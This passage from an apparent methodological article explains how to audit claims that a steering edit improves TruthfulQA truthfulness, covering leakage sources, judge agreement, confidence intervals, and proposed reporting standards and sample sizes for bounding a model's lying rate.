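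| The same judge chose the configuration and graded the final answers | An edit tuned to the judge's mistakes | Unknown |
| The paper doesn't give the number of earlier versions | Adaptive reuse | Unknown |
| The model's training data is newer than TruthfulQA | Memorized questions | Unknown, in either direction |

The limits of 1.0 and 2.9 points assume that the leak turned every affected answer from wrong to right in the edited model only. The estimates for fold reuse come from the selection-bias formula and are averages, so the bias in a single experiment could be larger. The pessimistic figures add up to 7.2 points, which would leave a gain of 1.8 points. A more realistic estimate is about 2 points of inflation, nearly all from fold reuse.

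*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) gives another reason to focus most on fold reuse. Across 2,047 ordinary datasets, it found a standardized effect of 0.27 for leakage through screening but only 0.08 for leakage through PCA, a data-preparation step. Those effect sizes don't carry over to steering, but they suggest checking how researchers selected a result before checking how they prepared the data.

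Uncertainty about the judge is the easiest to reduce, because the auditor can ask another judge to grade the published answers. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), two language models labelled the same 408 answers used to build a truthfulness edit and agreed on 83.8% of them. One rated 68% of the answers true and the other 57%. When the researchers rebuilt the edit with the second set of labels, it still improved truthfulness without retuning. This is reassuring about the labels used to build that edit, but it doesn't test the final grading in the invented paper.

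The auditor also has to consider whether the gain is due to chance. If the edit changed 20% of the grades, the confidence interval around the 9-point gain is about 3 points either way. The invented paper reports a standard deviation of 0.6 points over five random seeds, but every run used the same two halves. If splitting the data into new halves changed the result by 5 points, as separate runs did for ITI, the interval would include zero.

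The edit probably improves TruthfulQA scores, but the paper doesn't establish a gain of 9 points. The known leaks are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though unknown leaks and the lack of repeats could matter more. The paper also can't show that editing beats prompting, because it doesn't test a prompt containing the same labelled questions. Nor can it show that the model became more honest, because it tests only truthfulness. Nested cross-validation on five new splits of the benchmark would resolve most of the doubt about the size of the gain.

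An auditor should enter "unknown" wherever a paper discloses nothing. Treating silence as zero leakage would make the least open papers look the cleanest.

### Two standards

A small team can meet a reasonable minimum without special software or outside help:

- Lock at least 400 test questions before tuning, and publish the full list with each question's role.
- Report how many configurations the team tried, including abandoned ones.
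- Score the locked edit once, and publish both models' answers and grades for every question.
- Include a prompt that uses the same labelled questions and gets the same amount of tuning.
- Run at least one outside dataset without changing the edit.
- State every known leak, with a limit on its effect or the word "unknown".

With 20 configurations each for the edit and the prompt, this takes about 17,600 answers on TruthfulQA, plus the outside test. A team that can't generate that many answers can try fewer configurations.

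Claims about safety need stronger evidence, because people may rely on the edit to stop a model from deceiving them. Someone outside the team should hold new, private test questions and run the scoring, releasing as little information as possible through a guarded holdout. The developer should publish pass marks in advance for truthfulness, honesty under pressure and side effects, and report the worst result as well as the average. The tests should cover both users who are right and users who are wrong, and compare the edit with random directions matched by KL divergence. Human graders should check the automatic judge on answers from both the edited and unedited models, with a minimum agreement level set beforehand. A second team should then reproduce the result on another family of models.

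The test set also has to be large enough to support the claim. If an edited model tells no lies on $n$ independent test questions, the 95% upper limit on its rate of lying is about $3/n$. A perfect result on 408 questions is compatible with a lying rate as high as 1 in 136. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions with no lies. Either result applies only to situations like those in the test.
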